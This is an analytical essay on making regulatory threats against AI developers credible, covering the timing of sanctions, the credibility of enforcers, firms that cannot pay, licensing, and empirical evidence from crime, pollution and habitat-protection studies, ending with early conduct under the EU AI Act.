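The same threat deters the company if the lag averages less than about 14 months, makes it hurry if the lag is between 14 months and about eight years, and has no effect on its pace if the lag is longer. With a lag of 18 months, the sanction's effect also depends on its size. Below $4.8bn, the company starts at its normal pace, because hurrying isn't worth the cost. Between $4.8bn and $14bn, it starts and hurries, and it stays out only above $14bn. A legislature that raises a penalty from $3bn to $10bn could therefore make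 matters worse by causing the company to hurry, although raising it above $14bn would keep the company out if it could pay.

The argument is weakest on τ, because nobody knows how large a lead would put a company beyond the reach of its own government, or whether any lead would. A company that thinks it would need 20 years gains almost nothing by getting there one year sooner. The motive to hurry is more plausible for a state, which no court can shut down in any case. Governments that fear a preventive attack on a weapons programme have long faced a similar calculation.

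Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the danger itself may not slow such a race. If a rival is going to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, a developer faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it deploys first or waits, so its choice depends only on the prize.

The same reasoning applies to a response that falls on the whole industry. Suppose governments are likely to ban advanced AI development everywhere after the first serious accident. The ban would hurt a careful company as much as the company that caused the accident, so the prospect of it gives neither a reason to be careful. It may even give both a reason to finish before an accident happens. A penalty on only the responsible company would give each company a reason to be careful, but Tan calculates that with two competitors the penalty would have to reach twice the cost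 of the catastrophe, which no company could pay.

Tan's result depends on the rival deploying regardless. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players decide before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. A threat may therefore be more useful before developers have committed to racing.

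When states agree to pause development, the time available to respond to a violation can shrink even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause with one six months behind the other. If the country behind secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, so if it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.7 months.

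In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from undetected cheating, and 1.0 from cheating that the other side discovers in time. Complying is therefore the better choice if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent. As the window shrinks from 12 months to 5.7, inspections must be about twice as intensive to maintain that chance. By month 19, the inspections needed would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

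Gan assumes that a response can no longer work once the cheating country has caught up. This is a strong assumption, because in the paper's own simulation the leading country restarts after three years and still reaches the final level of capability first. A late response might still work, unless the cheating country could use its temporary lead to do something irreversible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies a similar test to threats of sabotage between states, requiring that detection and response take less time than a secret advance.

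### Rules that give less reason to hurry

Extending a rule to existing models removes the reward for beating its starting date. In the deadline example, if next year's stronger enforcement also covered runs begun this year, an unsafe run would have an expected cost of $0.505bn if begun now and $0.44bn if begun after waiting, so the threat would slightly favour delay. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, partly took this approach. It gave providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 two more years to comply. It exempted most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, that were already on the market when their rules took effect, unless their design later changed significantly.

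Many legal systems restrict punishment for conduct that was lawful at the time. A legislature can avoid most of this problem by regulating what a developer does with an old model from now on, for instance by requiring it to test and secure any model it still operates. This does not help if the developer has already published the model's weights, since it can't recall them. The legislature can also give shorter notice, though careful firms then have less time to prepare. If the lab in the earlier example had learned of the month-15 rule only in month 6, even its fastest rush would have ended in month 15.4.

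A minimum standard avoids the problem with waiting periods, because announcing early doesn't help a developer whose model isn't good enough. In Qi's example, the best standard is a quality of 0.93, which both firms reach at t = 2.64. They can't release sooner, and they have no reason to wait longer, because even a firm without a rival would prefer to release at t = 2.40. A charge equal to the harm done would delay the first release only from t = 0.38 to t = 0.78, because firms would still compete to be first.

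A low standard can backfire. Qi overlooks this by assuming that both firms would release at 0.38 without a standard. Suppose the regulator requires a quality of 0.5. Both firms then release as soon as they reach it, because half the market now is worth more to each than 30 percent later. The first model improves from 0.32 to 0.5, but the second gets worse, from 0.91 to 0.5. Total harm, which Qi measures by squaring each model's shortfall in quality, rises slightly, from 0.47 to 0.50.

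A standard can also be too strict to meet in time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a limit of about 1.6 percent a month on each lab's catastrophe risk requires safety research to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. This would take at least 17 months, even if the lab did nothing else. The lab has 30 months before it falls too far behind its rival, so the limit looks achievable. But if safety research turned out to be less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no lab could meet the limit before falling too far behind, and labs would again be tempted to evade it.

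A small early response can do more to prevent escape than a large late one. In the example with the table, if the lag were three years, the sanction would have to be $24bn instead of $12bn to keep the company from starting. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the $12bn sanction and add a penalty of about $3.5bn that arrives after three months on average, such as an order to suspend one product. Hurrying would barely help the company avoid that penalty, because even 12 months is usually too long to escape it. However, the regulator would have to act on much weaker evidence, and the company may doubt that it would.

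## What makes an enforcer's threat believable

A regulator that threatens to take a popular AI product off the market knows that doing so would deprive hospitals and government offices of a tool they rely on, and might lead to years in court. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, analysed threats like this, which the threatener would rather not carry out. A successful threat avoids these harms, but if it fails, the unsafe act has already happened and punishing it brings the enforcer more harm than benefit. A developer that understands this may ignore the threat.

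### Why the enforcer may back down

Game theorists analyse such situations by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Here the developer decides whether to start an unsafe training run, and if it does, the enforcer decides whether to punish. Suppose the enforcer would lose 5 from punishing, in lost services and legal bills, and gain 3 because other developers would take its next threat more seriously. Punishing would leave it 2 worse off than doing nothing, so it does nothing. The developer foresees this and starts the run.

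Now suppose that the enforcer loses 3 if it fails to punish, perhaps because parliament would cut its budget. It loses only 2 by punishing, so it would punish. The developer foresees that too and stays out, so neither side loses anything. Any penalty for inaction above 2 would have this effect if it were certain. If parliament might forgive the enforcer, a penalty of 3 works only if its probability is above two thirds.

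The enforcer gains the 3 in later respect only if it will face other developers later. As Schelling noted, an enforcer can stake its reputation on a threat only if similar issues will come up again. If the enforcer believes that this run will put the winner beyond anyone's control, it has no future developers to impress, so respect is worth nothing and the penalty for inaction must exceed 5. The threat is therefore least credible against such runs, which are the most important ones to deter.

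*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a well-meaning and far-sighted government faces this difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build. Economists call the government's plan not to build dams and levees time-inconsistent, because the government no longer wants to follow it when the time comes.

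Each developer that breaks the rule may make punishment less likely for the others. The house-builders benefit from each other in the same way, since a government would hardly build a dam for one house. A government could ban one company's unsafe model with fairly little disruption, because competitors could serve its customers. But if every leading company has trained an unsafe model, a ban would leave the country without advanced AI.

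Promises can be time-inconsistent too. Kydland and Prescott point out that once somebody has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected this would have little reason to invent. Similarly, a regulator that offers low fines to companies that confess is tempted to impose the full fine after a confession, and companies that expect this will keep quiet.

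Kydland and Prescott argue for rules that policymakers fix in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* bluntly states one such rule: "no flood relief, period." But a legislature under pressure from flooded voters could repeal that rule. A rule makes a threat credible only if policymakers would suffer for repealing or ignoring it.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can show that they mean a threat. They can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they back down, such as making a solemn public promise that would be embarrassing to break. They can also sink costs by spending money beforehand that they cannot recover whatever happens, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

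The penalty for inaction in the example makes it harder for the enforcer to back down. A minister could create such a penalty by promising on television to close any data centre that hosts an unreported run. Money already spent is gone whether or not the enforcer punishes, so it does not affect the choice between punishing and doing nothing. But it can show how much the government cares. A government that would pay at most $1bn to prevent unsafe runs would not spend $2bn on inspectors to discourage them, whereas one that would pay $10bn might.

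Some spending also reduces the enforcer's loss from punishing. The government could pay a second company to stand ready to take over the developer's public contracts. If that reduces the loss from 5 to 2, the enforcer gains more in respect than it loses, so it punishes even without a penalty for inaction.

Governments may not want to commit themselves in advance to carrying out a threat. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, draws on Cold War crises to argue, against Schelling, that states avoid binding themselves so that they can stay out of the wrong war. Legislators have less reason to avoid binding a regulator, because a wrongful fine does far less damage than a wrongful war and a court can order a refund. Reiter's argument applies more strongly to the sanctions a large developer would fear most, such as being closed down.

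### Six conditions

A threat of later enforcement has to meet six conditions: a clear line, detection in time, attribution, a sanction that outweighs the gain, the will to act, and assurance.

A threat needs a clear line, so that the developer knows which act will bring the response. Schelling warned that if the line is vague, both sides will want to decide afterwards that nobody crossed it. He advised attaching threats to visible acts, even harmless ones, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. A legislature could penalize starting a training run above a certain amount of computation without filing a test plan, which is easier to establish than "training a dangerous model". But a visible line can be in the wrong place. *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's critique of a plan for states to deter each other by sabotage, requires a line that nobody can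 avoid crossing on the way to the unwanted act. Developers can make a model considerably more capable after training, so one trained just below the threshold could still become dangerous.

For a threat to be believable, the enforcer must be able to detect a violation in time to stop it or take away the gain. Drawing the red line earlier in AI development allows more time to respond. MIRI objects to drawing it at fully automated AI research because whoever crosses that line might gain a decisive advantage very soon afterward.

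The enforcer must know whom to punish. Suppose a criminal used one of four companies' models in a cyberattack, and investigators cannot tell whose. If a court divides a $4bn penalty equally, the company whose carelessness made the attack possible pays $1bn, the same as each of its careful rivals. The court would have to raise the total to $16bn to make the careless company pay $4bn.

A sanction that depends on more steps is less likely to happen, so it must be larger to outweigh the developer's gain. For example, a sanction may require that the rule covers the developer's training run and that the enforcer notices in time, identifies the developer and acts. If the developer gives each of these four steps a probability of 0.8, given the steps before it, the overall probability is only about 0.41. The sanction must then be about 2.4 times the gain for the expected loss to match it.

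**The will to act.** An enforcer loses more by punishing a developer that is valuable to the state. If a company supplies the army, the enforcer's loss from punishing it might rise from 5 to 9, and the penalty for inaction would have to exceed 6 to make the threat believable. Developers can increase this loss deliberately. Schelling observed that the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act it is meant to prevent before anyone makes the threat, and that starting the act irreversibly can also work. A developer could sign long contracts with ministries while the regulator is still drafting its rules.

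**Assurance.** For a threat to deter a developer, the developer must expect to be spared if it complies. Schelling warned in *The Art of Commitment* that an enemy who expects an attack anyway has more reason to do what the threat was supposed to prevent, and to do it sooner. A developer is in that position if it expects the government to seize its project next year regardless of its safeguards. Schelling also thought governments say too much about what they will punish and too little about what would satisfy them.

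### When the developer cannot pay

A firm can lose no more than it has, and Shavell's model shows that this judgment-proof problem also leads firms to spend too little on safety. Suppose a company has $10bn in assets, and safeguards costing $1bn would cut the chance of a $100bn accident from 5 to 1 percent. The safeguards would reduce expected harm by $4bn, so they would be worth their cost to society. But they would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $0.4bn, from $0.5bn to $0.1bn, so the company would not buy them.

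The liability rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes, and in this example only a company with more than $25bn would buy the safeguards. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care pays nothing, so safeguards remove its whole expected loss and $20bn is enough.

Companies are unlikely to solve the problem by insuring themselves voluntarily. The company with $10bn would spend nine tenths of the premium for full cover on losses it would not otherwise bear. If a legislature made insurance compulsory and the insurer could check the safeguards, a fair premium would be $5bn without them and $1bn with them, so the company would buy the safeguards. If the insurer could not check them, it would have to charge the same premium either way, and the company would have even less reason for care than without insurance, because its own $10bn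 would no longer be at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds this contrast between insurers that can and cannot observe care, and notes that such requirements may also shut out firms with few assets. Insurers would find AI catastrophes particularly hard to price because they have no past claims to use as a guide.

A bond is money that a developer deposits beforehand and forfeits if it breaks the rule. The developer cannot spend or hide this money before the regulator acts, though a bond does not increase what the developer owns. The developer may also have to sue to get the money back, whereas with a fine the regulator has to pursue the developer. Bonds suit breaches such as an unreported run better than catastrophes, whose cost could exceed any deposit. The developer must also trust the regulator to return the deposit if it complies.

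### Ways to bind the enforcer

An automatic penalty leaves nobody the chance to back down. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) gives the example of import duties that many countries impose automatically when another country subsidizes its exports. The danger is that false alarms can also trigger the penalty. If one training run in 50 breaks the rule, and a monitoring system flags 90 percent of violations and 5 percent of lawful runs, nearly three quarters of the runs it flags will be lawful. Automatic penalties are therefore best for facts that need no interpretation, such as a missing test report, and for measures that are easy to reverse, such as a temporary halt to sales.

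A government can also delegate the decision. Schelling suggested an agent whose salary or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who is not responsible for the further losses. In the example, an independent agency that cares about the 3 in respect and ignores the 5 in damage would punish. But the government would still suffer the damage, so it would overrule the agency unless it would lose more than 2 by doing so, for instance in votes. The developer also has to believe that the agency is independent. Slantchev notes that a leader used to totalitarian government may refuse to believe that Congress constrains a president. A founder with friends in the cabinet may be just as sceptical about the agency.

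If a legislature authorizes sanctions in advance, the enforcer can act without waiting for an emergency law, but it is no more willing to act. Under a law that merely permits the agency to suspend a model, the agency's payoff from doing nothing is still 2 higher than its payoff from punishing. Inaction becomes worse for the agency if the law requires the suspension and lets outsiders sue when the agency fails to order it.

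Dividing a sanction into steps makes it easier to begin. Schelling's example is a man who wants to kick a dog and faces a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. Suppose the enforcer divides its sanction into five steps and loses 1 on each, but gains 1.5 of the 3 in respect from the first, suspending a single product. It takes that step willingly, which makes the next one more believable.

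Small penalties also help against salami tactics, in which an offender breaks a rule through a series of violations, each too small to provoke a large response. Schelling compares this to a child told to stay out of the water who wades in little by little. However, graduated penalties take time. If they come three months apart, a developer that finishes in five months will face only two.

### Licences and a decisive model

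If a licence expires unless the regulator renews it, a company loses its permission when the regulator does nothing. To fine a company, officials have to bring a case, but to stop it from releasing its next model, they only have to withhold approval. Refusing a new model is also less disruptive than withdrawing an old one, because no hospital depends on it yet. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, would require approval before a large training run and again before deployment. It recommends considering such approvals under any regime, to promote transparency and compliance.

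A company that needs future approvals has a reason to avoid unsafe runs now. Suppose it releases a new model every year, earns $2bn in profit from each, and discounts future money at 15 percent a year. Its future approvals are worth 2/0.15, or $13.3bn. If an unsafe run carries a 25 percent chance of losing them all, the expected cost is $3.3bn, compared with $0.2bn for the fine in the original example. This exceeds the $0.5bn gain from starting early, so starting early is no longer worthwhile.

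A company that expects its next model to be decisive calculates differently. Let h be the chance that the unsafe run gives it a lead worth another $50bn, after which no regulator could hold it back. Safe development offers no such chance. The company goes ahead when

0.5 + 50h > 3.3 · (1 − h)

The left side is the expected gain in billions of dollars, and the right side is the expected loss of future approvals. The company goes ahead if h is above about 5 percent. If the lead were worth $10bn, h would have to be above 21 percent. Even if the company were certain to lose its approvals unless it gained the lead, it would go ahead for a lead worth $50bn once h passed about 20 percent. The decision depends on the company's own estimate of h, so an overconfident founder is as hard to deter as one whose estimate is correct.

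Such a company may not need approval to deploy. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the company, among the main challenges for its scheme. A model that speeds up AI research could be most valuable when used internally. Requiring approval before training would help, but only if the regulator can detect training runs that nobody applied for.

### A checklist for any institution

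MIRI uses a seven-item checklist to judge threats between states. The list below adds attribution and assurance, which matter as much for a regulator or a court. It leaves out whether the target responds to incentives at all, because that depends on the developer rather than the enforcer. Strength on one item often cannot make up for failure on another, just as a larger fine has no effect on a training run that nobody detects.

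| Condition | Questions to ask | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Can a developer tell beforehand whether its run breaks the rule? Could it do the harm without breaking it? | Officials decide afterwards what counted as dangerous |
| Detection in time | How soon after the act can the first binding measure take effect? Could the developer finish before then? | Officials learn of runs from the news |
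| Attribution | Can investigators prove which company was responsible? | Several companies' models could have caused the harm |
| Sanction that outweighs the gain | Does the sanction, multiplied by its probability, exceed the gain from going ahead? Can the company pay it? | The fine is small beside the prize or exceeds the company's assets |
| Will to act | What does the enforcer lose by punishing, and what by doing nothing? Who can overrule it? | The state depends on the developer and has no substitute |
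| Assurance | Is a developer that complies safe from the sanction? | Companies expect a ban or seizure whatever they do |

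## What experiments and natural experiments show about delayed penalties

Researchers have tested threats of punishment in laboratory experiments, where they set the odds, size and timing of a fine, and in natural experiments, where a law changes the penalty for some people but not for others like them. The studies below cover offenders, paper mills, forest owners and coal plants rather than AI developers, so how far they apply to AI is a matter of judgement.

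### Certainty and severity

Although the condition for deterrence gives equal weight to the chance of detection and the size of the sanction, real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of detection. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters far more than the punishment does. If offenders see only a slim chance of getting caught, even a very harsh sentence has little effect. Another review, Tyler (2024), also ranks certainty above severity, with the speed of punishment between them.

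Florida provides a test of whether more severe penalties deter crime, because its courts treat offenders as adults from their eighteenth birthday. The expected prison term for a felony jumps overnight, while little else changes for the offender. *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009) uses arrest records to compare offending just before and just after that birthday. The odds of offending fell by about 2 percent, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of 11 percent or more. Lee and McCrary calculate that making sentences 10 percent longer would reduce offending by young people by at most 1.3 percent.

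*Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, an earlier version of the paper, concluded that young offenders must be extremely impatient, short-sighted or both. Alternatively, many 18-year-olds may not know how much harsher the adult courts are.

Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, measured offenders' impatience more directly. A large collective pardon in Italy left otherwise similar offenders facing different sentences if they offended again. Mastrobuoni and Rivers used the reoffending rates to estimate that offenders on average give a punishment one year away 74 percent of the weight of an immediate one. At that rate, doubling a sentence from five years to ten adds only 22 percent to its weight, because the extra years are so far off.

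If a company discounted the future as heavily as the Italian offenders did, the expected cost of the delayed fine in the original example would fall from $0.20bn to $0.12bn. Companies are probably more patient than people who have recently left prison, although a founder who expects the AI race to be over in two years may not be.

Some laboratory results conflict with the field evidence. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen found that raising the fine deterred participants more than an equivalent rise in the probability of paying it. One explanation is that laboratory participants know the exact odds and fine, whereas a burglar has to guess both. Risk aversion could also produce this result, as Becker's theory predicts.

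### What delay does by itself

Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, varied the timing of a penalty while keeping its size and probability the same. Their 296 participants played 28 rounds of a card game at a Harvard laboratory. In each round they guessed which of 32 cards the computer had drawn, earning 10 units for a correct guess and 4 for a wrong one. On four occasions they could cheat by looking at the card first. Cheating could also reduce a donation to Doctors Without Borders, so that participants would see it as wrong and not just part of the game.

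Each act of cheating had a 25 percent chance of being caught by an investigation. A participant who was caught lost 10 units and had to sit out a round. Cheating still earned more on average, about 6.5 units compared with 4.2 for an honest guess. Each participant played one of four versions of the game.

| Version | Cheat learns the verdict | Penalty follows | Share of opportunities used to cheat |
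|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | In the same round | 1 round after cheating | 38.2% |
| Late penalty | In the same round | 3 rounds after cheating | 53.2% |
| Late verdict | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds after cheating | 50.4% |
| Late verdict and later penalty | 2 rounds later | 5 rounds after cheating | 37.5% |

In an experiment by Buckenmaier and colleagues, a penalty three rounds away deterred less than an immediate one, as discounting predicts. But the longest delay deterred as well as no delay, which discounting cannot explain. The researchers suggest that people dread waiting to learn whether they will be punished, and that punishment should be either swift or both late and uncertain.

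The results don't support that advice very well, and a regulator would be unwise to leave companies in suspense because of them. Participants with a late verdict waited in the same uncertainty, yet they cheated almost as often as those who learned the verdict immediately and paid later. Dread would have to deter cheating only when combined with a further delay, which none of the theories that Buckenmaier and colleagues tested predicts. Each group also had only 66 to 85 people, and some of the differences are marginally significant.

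The delays were also short. A session lasted about 45 minutes and everyone received their money at the end, so a late fine cost participants as much as an early one. More importantly, nobody could use the delay to escape the fine, which is the main danger of long delays in AI enforcement.

Field evidence on the speed of punishment is hard to interpret because faster punishment is often also more certain. Buckenmaier and colleagues describe Hawaii's HOPE programme, which typically jails people on probation for several days immediately after each detected violation. A pilot reduced drug use and crime, though later researchers have questioned how well the programme works overall. Any benefit may come from punishing every detected violation rather than from punishing quickly.

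Penalties also change later behaviour more when they arrive quickly. Drivers slow down after a speeding ticket, and the effect is more than twice as large if the ticket arrives within a month of the offence. But this measures how drivers respond to a penalty they have received, whereas a threat has to deter people who have not yet offended.

### Fines that reach other companies

Some of the best evidence on companies comes from paper mills. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine reduced the rate of water pollution violations among mills across the state by about two thirds in the following year. Violations fell almost as much at mills that weren't fined as at the mill that was.

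Looking only at the fined mill would therefore miss most of the benefit. If a state had 20 mills and all of them responded about equally, 95 percent of the improvement would occur at the 19 unfined mills. However, about 98 percent of plants already kept within the limit on suspended solids, so a fall of two thirds in violations would mean going from roughly two violators in a hundred to fewer than one.

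Shimshack and Ward provide evidence that punishing one offender can make an enforcer's threats considerably more credible, because a fine leads other mills to expect that the regulator will act against them too. But regulators do not fine mills at random, so part of the estimated effect could come from other changes in a state that was becoming stricter.

*The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews the research and finds that inspections and sanctions significantly reduce emissions as well as violations. Without the drop in emissions, fewer recorded violations might only mean that mills had become better at staying within the letter of their permits. Similar evidence for AI would need to show that enforcement makes models safer, not just that it leads developers to write longer safety reports.

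Environmental regulators make their threats believable through extensive routine enforcement. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, the US Environmental Protection Agency carried out 19,000 inspections and completed more than 3,000 civil cases in fiscal year 2011. Companies paid $168m in fines, but enforcement also required them to invest about $19bn in pollution controls, more than a hundred times as much. Polluters may therefore worry mostly about being ordered to install equipment, and much less about the fine.

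*When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution from 116 pulp and paper mills between 1979 and 1990, found that plants owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. Shimshack warns in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* that deterrence does not explain all environmental conduct. Some of a mill's caution may come from pressure by its customers, its neighbours or its own managers, and a regulator that credits all of it to fines will overestimate how well fines work.

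### Cutting trees before the birds arrive

Unlike the offenders discussed so far, who broke rules that already applied to them, landowners in North Carolina could legally avoid a rule by acting before it applied. The endangered red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees. Once the birds settle on private land, the Endangered Species Act prohibits the owner from damaging their habitat. Under the 1985 guidelines, protecting a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. An owner whose land had no woodpeckers yet could cut down the pines to prevent any from settling there.

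Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, describe the owner's choice with a simple model. It pays to cut early if

g · d · L > C

where g is the chance that birds will settle, d is the chance that the government will detect them, L is the income the owner would then lose, and C is the cost of cutting before the best time. If L is $200,000 and the two chances multiply to 10 percent, the owner cuts early as long as doing so costs less than $20,000.

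In this model, better detection makes matters worse. A higher d raises the expected loss from waiting but not from cutting early, because an owner who has already cut the trees has nothing left to detect. Adding inspectors therefore deters violations of the rule but encourages owners to escape it by cutting their trees first.

Lueck and Michael tested the model with surveys of 1,199 private forest plots between 1984 and 1990. They compared plots by the number of woodpecker colonies nearby, allowing for differences in the age, value and type of the trees. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 percent chance of harvest if no colonies lived within 15 miles and a 50.9 percent chance if many did. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years earlier on average than owners near few. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years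 instead of 70, the average would fall by three years.

Most owners near the birds thus behaved much like owners elsewhere, but the minority who cut early could still do considerable damage. In the Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers, Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting in response to the threat of regulation removed enough forest for 21 to 67 colonies under ideal conditions. The higher figure is close to the 84 colonies that the law was protecting on private land there in the early 1980s.

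The estimates are less certain than they look. The effect was statistically significant for colonies within 10 or 15 miles but not for those within 5, perhaps because some of the closest plots were already restricted. Other work supports the general finding. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber and to clear whole stands. Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found the response among industrial landowners but not among other private owners. This may be because companies calculate more carefully, or because forest companies can change their harvests more easily.

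In a later paper, Lueck and Michael (2004) found that the rush had not lasted and that there was little early cutting in the 1990s. During that decade, the government halved the acreage that an owner had to protect for each colony. It also introduced Safe Harbor agreements, which promised owners who protected their existing birds that they would face no further restrictions. Both changes reduced the expected loss from waiting, and Safe Harbor also assured owners that they would not be penalized for complying, which a threat needs to work. The timing is consistent with these changes ending the rush, but it does not establish which change mattered or whether something else was responsible. On national forests in the Pacific Northwest, where no private owner stood to lose the timber, the same law reduced harvests.

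An announcement can set off a much sharper rush to avoid regulation than a vague prospect of it. When North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount in a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) reports a similar rush in Boiling Spring Lakes, where residents felled mature pines after learning that officials were mapping habitat. Both accounts are anecdotes, but in each case people had an easy way to escape the rule and knew they had little time.

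### Coal plants that mostly did not rush

The US Acid Rain Program gave an industry several years' notice and produced much less of a rush. A law signed in November 1990 capped sulphur dioxide emissions from the dirtiest coal-fired power plants, starting in January 1995. If the green paradox held, mine owners would sell more coal before the cap took effect, which would lower prices and lead plants to burn more coal, and dirtier coal.

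Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested these predictions using records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. They compared plants that the cap would cover first with plants in the same states that were already largely subject to federal emission limits.

As predicted, coal for immediate delivery was about 9 percent cheaper in 1990–92 than in the preceding three years, and the discount on high-sulphur coal grew. This part of the study has no comparison group, so other changes in the coal market could explain some of the fall. Despite the lower prices, the plants did not buy more coal overall or switch to dirtier coal. On the spot market, where they bought coal outside long-term contracts, they chose cleaner coal than before.

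A rise in coal purchases, of some 14 to 17 percent relative to the other plants that the cap would cover first, appeared only at plants that bought more than 40 percent of their coal on the spot market. Most plants had contracts lasting around ten years, so they could not take advantage of a temporary fall in price. Many also ran close to full capacity. Mine owners had a reason to hurry, but their customers could not easily absorb the extra coal.

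Some states required plants to submit compliance plans for approval before the cap began. Di Maria and colleagues find that plants in these states seem to have reduced the sulphur content of their coal early. A regulator could likewise ask AI developers, well before a rule applies, how they intend to meet it. A company that has described its safeguards to a regulator would find it harder to start a training run without them.

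### What carries over to AI developers

AI companies are more like Friesen's laboratory participants than like teenagers in Florida, because they employ lawyers who can read the maximum fine in the statute and follow a regulator's decisions. The severity of a penalty may therefore matter more to them than research on street crime suggests. Detection still matters, but a company will respond to a larger sanction if it believes it would have to pay.

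More skilled offenders may also have more to lose. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2018), in *Optimizing Criminal Behaviour and the Disutility of Prison*, studied how bank robbers weigh the extra money from staying another minute against the greater risk of arrest. The choices of the more skilled robbers implied a stronger wish to avoid prison, so longer sentences might deter them in particular. Similarly, a leading AI developer has a more valuable lawful business to lose than a struggling one. But it may also have a better chance of gaining a lead so decisive that enforcers could never punish it, a prospect bank robbers don't have.

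The evidence from paper mills is a useful guide to ordinary breaches, such as missing reports or poor security. Mills discharge waste continuously and their violations are limited in scale, so a regulator can punish one mill and then see the others improve. A handful of AI developers could learn from each other's fines in the same way, perhaps faster, since each follows its rivals closely. But the effect would be too small to deter violations that bring a large gain. In the original example, if the regulator's reputation made punishment certain after detection, the expected cost would rise from $0.20bn to $0.39bn, still less than the $0.5bn gain from starting early. A reputation also wouldn't help against a violation that puts the developer beyond the regulator's reach.

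The evidence on delay is even less informative about such a violation. In all these settings the police, the courts and the environmental agencies survived every offence, so none of the studies measured how people behave when a successful offence would let them escape punishment permanently.

The forest owners most closely resemble a developer with one irreversible act available, because a felled tree can no longer house woodpeckers. Their conduct shows that people will destroy what a rule is meant to protect when acting early is legal, cheap and permanently effective. A developer is in that position if a new rule exempts existing models or if the developer can publish a model's weights before the rule applies. Cutting early cost the forest owners little because pines can be harvested commercially at 30 to 35 years, whereas a rushed training run uses chips that could be earning revenue from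 customers.

The forest owners also had no rivals to beat. An AI developer in a close race may already be moving as fast as its chips allow, so an announced rule can hardly speed it up. Such a developer is like the coal plants that were running near capacity under long contracts. A developer that has spare computing power, or that had planned to wait, is more like the plants that bought on the spot market, and a regulator should expect most of the speed-up to come from developers of this kind.

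## How AI developers have behaved under threatened enforcement

The EU AI Act has threatened AI developers with enforcement on a known schedule. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those providers on 2 August 2026. If the threat influences developers, their conduct should have changed as one of these dates approached or passed.

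### Telling enforcement apart from other motives

A change near one of these dates may have another cause. A company may become more careful to protect its reputation, keep its customers or avoid lawsuits, or because its own staff think a model is dangerous. It may also postpone a release for lack of computing power. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) sorts the reasons organisations abandon AI projects into six categories. Legal and regulatory concerns are one, and the others are ethical concerns, stakeholder objections, technical difficulties, lack of resources and changes in priorities.

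Comparing a company's behavior across regions helps to separate these motives. If a company sells a model in the United States but withholds it from Europe, European rules are a likely reason, since most other motives would apply in both places. Training decisions can't be compared this way, because a company usually trains a model once for the whole world. Outsiders have to rely on the timing of a change and the company's explanation, and a company would rather describe a pause as responsible than as a response to the risk of a fine.

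### Signatures and paperwork

Most leading developers accepted the EU's rules before the EU could fine them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all.

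The signatures are weak evidence of deterrence. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and signing gives them an easier way to prove that they comply. A company that already had most of the required safeguards gave up little by signing. Meta's refusal does not show that it was ignoring the threat, since the Act binds it anyway.

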